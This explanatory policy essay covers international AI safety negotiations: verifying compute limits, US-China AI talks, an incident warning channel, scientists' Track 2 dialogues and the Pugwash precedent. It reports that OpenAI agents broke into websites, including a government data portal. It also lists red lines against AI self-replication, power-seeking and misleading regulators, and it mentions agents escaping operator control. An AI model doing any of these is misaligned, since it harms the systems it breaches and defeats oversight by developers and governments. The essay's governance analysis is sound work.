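At a more recent meeting, AI experts agreed on priorities for safety research in a single day. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore, in the same week as a large machine learning conference. They came from universities, government institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out on 8 May.

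It sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after deployment. Under the first, for example, the participants wanted better ways to measure dangerous abilities. Negotiators would need that knowledge to complete the Manchester sentence.

The organisers had a draft ready and could draw on Bengio's report, which had come out three months earlier. Research priorities are also easy to combine. If one group wants better tests and another wants better monitoring, the text can include both, and no company has to delay a product. To set a limit on release, negotiators have to choose one number, and someone may lose money. The Singapore meeting is therefore a good model for a host who wants scientists to agree on research priorities, but not for one who wants a standard that developers must meet.

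### Checking that developers keep to a limit

Even a precise limit does little good if rivals suspect one another of breaking it. Verifying a limit on training would require establishing where the chips that could train a model over the limit are, what their owners used them for, and who may inspect them.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them to train a forbidden model. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what developers get from Nvidia's H100, the 5,000 chips would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days, which is above the EU's figure. An inspector who picked 59 of the company's chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 5,000.

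This calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the chips and can tell from a chip what its owner did with it. The first assumption requires governments to track sales, resales and scrapped equipment. To meet the second, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots matched them. Engineers would have to build and test such a system and convince each government that the others could not tamper with it.

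A limit on deployment needs different checks. An inspector would have to confirm that the model on a company's servers is the version that passed the test. A digital fingerprint of the weights could show this, but any update to the weights changes the fingerprint. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that later training can matter, so the rule would have to define how large a change requires a new test. It would also have to cover the safeguards and the token budget, which a company can alter without changing the weights. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably withdraw them.

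All of this requires access that companies and governments dislike giving. A company will worry that inspectors could leak its methods, and a government may use the same data centres for secret work. Specialists have to work out how inspectors can check whether a rule is being followed while learning as little else as possible. Someone also has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear.

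Leaders can commission experts to settle technical standards, as they did for detecting nuclear tests. In 1958, US President Dwight Eisenhower and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to send scientists to Geneva to study how to detect violations of a test ban. Experts from eight countries met from 1 July to 21 August and designed a monitoring network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. The two governments then argued for years about inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

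The Geneva experts needed just over seven weeks for a first design, although they were studying physical signals that scientists already knew how to record. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would be looking for a particular use of ordinary-looking computers. The technical work might go faster today, but a group of presidents could not do it in an afternoon at a summit.

### Before, at and after the meeting

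A host can still get a useful technical result from a short meeting by giving the leaders only the decisions that need leaders.

| When | What to settle | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The danger in question, two or three candidate tests, trial results from several institutes, a list of disputed choices | Institutes, company testers and outside researchers |
| At the meeting | Which danger comes first, who writes the standard, who pays, the deadline, access to models, and what applies until the standard is ready | Leaders and company heads |
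| After | Tasks, budgets, number of runs, scoring, inspection methods and dates for revision | A technical group with full-time staff |

The trial results may be the most valuable part of the preparation. If three institutes test the same model in advance and get 73, 78 and 83, the leaders will see that they cannot simply write "80" into the text. According to AISI's summary, the French institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. A host needs to be able to answer both questions before asking for a threshold.

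At the meeting, the leaders could replace the Manchester sentence with something like this: "By 30 September 2028, NAAIMES will publish a test of autonomous attacks on a defended network. Britain will pay ten full-time staff until then. Each company that signs will give at least three institutes access to its newest model, with its safeguards on and off, and will let them publish the results." This goes further than the common framework the Paris signatories promised, because it specifies a test, an author, a budget and a date. The score would be set later, by people who have seen the trial results.

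The text should also say what companies must do until the standard is ready. At Asilomar, the existing pause made scientists want detailed rules. An AI company that can release models freely until a standard appears has good reason to let the work go slowly. The strictest temporary rule would ban the release of any model that has finished AISI's simulated attack even once. But Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both done so by May 2026, so companies would probably refuse. They might accept a milder rule that lets only customers whose identity they have checked use such a model for hacking tasks.

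## Talks between American and Chinese scientists and governments

The United States and China own most of the computing power behind frontier models. Brookings cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. A limit on frontier models would have little effect without them. But the two governments distrust each other, so their officials and experts have mostly aimed for much smaller results.

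### What rivals can agree on

When trust is low, an agreement has to be worth having even if the other side might cheat. A limit on training doesn't meet this standard without verification, because a country that obeys the limit falls behind if its rival cheats.

The American and Chinese governments can realistically agree on a shared description of a danger. If both write that an AI agent could break into a foreign hospital's network by accident, neither gives anything up, and later negotiators don't have to argue about whether the problem exists. A single agreed sentence can also work if it rules out something neither side wants to do. For example, neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war on its behalf, so each has its own reasons to keep a promise not to allow it. A contact point for incidents is useful even between enemies, because a government that mistakes an accident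 for an attack may retaliate.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

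When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement doesn't stop either country from using AI to analyse the radar data on which a president would base that decision, and neither can inspect the other's command system. But China had not joined the United States, Britain and France in making a similar promise in 2022.

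The next agreement came quickly, at least in public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The proposal left out chip export controls, which probably helped because the two sides did not have to settle their biggest technology dispute first.

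The two governments' accounts of the September agreement differ mainly in vocabulary. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention an agreement to change the term and uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

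### The November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place, and no public result is known.

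The Shenzhen meeting produced statements about AI from both sides but no known joint text. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Bessent went further the next day, saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

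That would extend the Lima sentence from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech article also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, a general could authorize a week of bombing and leave every later decision to software.

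Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. That same week he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two presidents is not global regulation, but he might not support agreements reached at larger summits.

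| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In only one |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI | United States: China's misuse of AI. China: American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No important difference on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | United States: the term "super intelligence" |
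| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI, in general terms | United States: humans in major military operations, "joint guardrails" |

The middle column deserves the most weight in judging such talks, because the other government can later deny claims in the last column, even if they are true. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military promise in writing.

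### How an incident channel would work

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government could assure the second that this was not a deliberate attack. The channel should solve this problem. OpenAI has already acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

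A warning helps officials tell an accident from an attack, because an attacker would rarely send one. Suppose American officials find AI agents from a Chinese company in the control system of a power grid, and consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They also expect that China would have warned them by then in 90 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks. A warning would then lower the chance that this was an attack from 50 to about 5 per cent, while the absence of one would raise it to about 90 per cent.

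The channel therefore makes silence look much more suspicious, even though the Chinese government may be silent only because the company has not noticed what its agents are doing. If China learns of accidents so slowly that it can warn of only 30 per cent of them in time, silence should raise the estimate to just 58 per cent. American officials who still expect China to warn them of 90 per cent of accidents could badly overreact. Each government needs to know how quickly the other country's developers must report accidents to their own authorities.

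The channel also needs people to answer alerts. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks, according to UDN, and Brookings notes that a June 2026 executive order gave the US Treasury the job of setting up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A finance ministry is an odd choice for answering alerts at night. It would make more sense for the agencies that handle cyberattacks to run a duty office on each side, with interpreters, and to test the line often. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, have long exchanged test messages every hour.

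The duty officer then needs to know what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article as LaRoche, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, says in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two governments must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how fast, what to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

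One possible definition is "An AI system run from one country has entered or disrupted computers in the other, without its operator intending this, or has escaped its operator's control and could do so." This covers a runaway agent but leaves out deliberate spying, which neither government would report anyway, and most thefts of models. It covers a market crash only if an AI system caused it by breaking into or disrupting computers in the other country.

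A useful warning can leave out most secrets.

| Information | Send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident began, and whether it is over | Yes | The other side can check its own records |
| Network addresses the agents use | Yes | The other side can block them |
| Whether the operator has shut the model down | Yes | The other side knows whether to expect more |
| The flaw that let the agents out | After repair | Someone else could exploit it |
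| Model weights and training methods | No | The other side can defend itself without them |
| How the government found out | No | This could expose its intelligence sources |

Even a well-designed channel can fail for political reasons. In August 2022, China suspended several sets of military talks in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead three days after the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, but a duty office should be able to operate even when the two presidents are on bad terms.

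A government may also keep quiet because it fears demands for compensation, so the agreement should say that a warning is not an admission of liability. A government could send a false warning to disguise an attack as an accident, but the warning would reveal the attack. The signatories of the Paris Call would face many of the same questions if they built the warning mechanism they promised to explore.

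### The scientists' dialogues

A Track 2 dialogue is a discussion between experts from different countries who do not officially represent their governments. The participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it, and officials can disown it if it is badly received.

The best-known series of talks on the dangers of advanced AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, the home of the foundation that later organised the Dumfries House meeting. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. The meetings lasted a few days and had a few dozen participants at most.

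About two dozen people signed the Beijing statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Zhipu. It proposed five red lines for AI systems. In paraphrase, no system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
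- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

These are more specific than most statements of principles, but their terms still need definitions. For example, the OpenAI agents' break-ins may or may not have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much harm counts as serious.

The Shanghai statement concentrated on enforcement. It asked governments to require developers to show that a model is safe before deploying it, and to agree on red lines that others can verify. It also called for investment in systems that are safe by design. Later, Gilad Abiri proposed pre-release duties as the next subject for the two governments in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and Bessent wanted to compare testing methods. But governments and companies had been discussing pre-release tests since Bletchley, so neither is good evidence that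 the Shanghai statement had an effect.

It is unclear whether the group met in 2026. Other Track 2 contacts seem to have continued, since Yuyuan Tantian says it consulted a central participant in American-Chinese talks of this kind before the November exchange.

The best evidence that the scientists influenced policy comes from China. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework. It warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, which overlaps with two of the Beijing red lines. Several Chinese participants also had official connections. Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan led the government's expert committee on AI governance. But the framework may have drawn these ideas from researchers elsewhere, who had written about the same dangers for years.

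A similar link exists in Britain. The Dumfries House passage on absolute limits lists three dangers, and the Beijing statement covers all of them. Ditchley hosted the first dialogue, so its staff probably knew the red lines, but the drafting was confidential. There is no comparable sign that any of the statements changed American policy.

### What Pugwash achieved

The older model for such talks is the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons. The first brought 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

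The dispute over underground nuclear tests shows how scientists' ideas could reach a leader. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations, nicknamed black boxes, that would record tremors without foreign staff. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The scientists' proposal had given the two governments something new to negotiate over, but Kennedy's government wanted more inspections, and the two sides did not agree on a number.

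Some historians also credit Pugwash with helping to persuade Soviet officials that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts between scientists changed Soviet policy, but mainly when the scientists had access to the leaders.

Others doubt that Pugwash made much difference. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to limit missile defences, including the cost. Participants also wrote much of the early history of Pugwash. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could travel, and some American politicians dismissed the conferences as Soviet propaganda. China's government has similar influence over its scientists, so they are less independent, but someone in Beijing probably reads what they bring home.

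### Must the United States and China agree first?

Stanford University's AI100 project, which studies AI's long-term effects on society, concluded in November 2026 that international AI safety talks had made no progress and that only cooperation between the United States and China could produce rules. The project also criticized both countries for treating AI as a contest they must win, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which summarizes its report.

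This is convincing for a limit on development, since all other countries have only about a tenth of the computing power between them. But waiting for a full agreement may take a long time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is a good argument for smaller steps. Three allies made the promise in 2022, in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, and Xi affirmed it that November. Company promises have also spread without a treaty. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed their own safety commitments, which resembled those from Seoul. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could cooperate with China first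 and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly.

Smaller steps can also move countries away from a common agreement. In the summer of 2026, according to Brookings, 29 countries signed up to found a World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China, while Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, grew to 24 members. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain deal with nine countries that November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to exclusive "small circles" (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

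A smaller group is more likely to help bring about a wider deal if its rivals could adopt the result without joining. China is unlikely to copy an agreement meant to secure chips for America's partners, but it could copy a definition of an AI incident. Middle powers that want a wider deal could therefore start with a warning channel of their own. If Britain, France and Canada ran one for a year and published the number of alerts, the false alarms and the response times, America and China would have a tested procedure to adopt.
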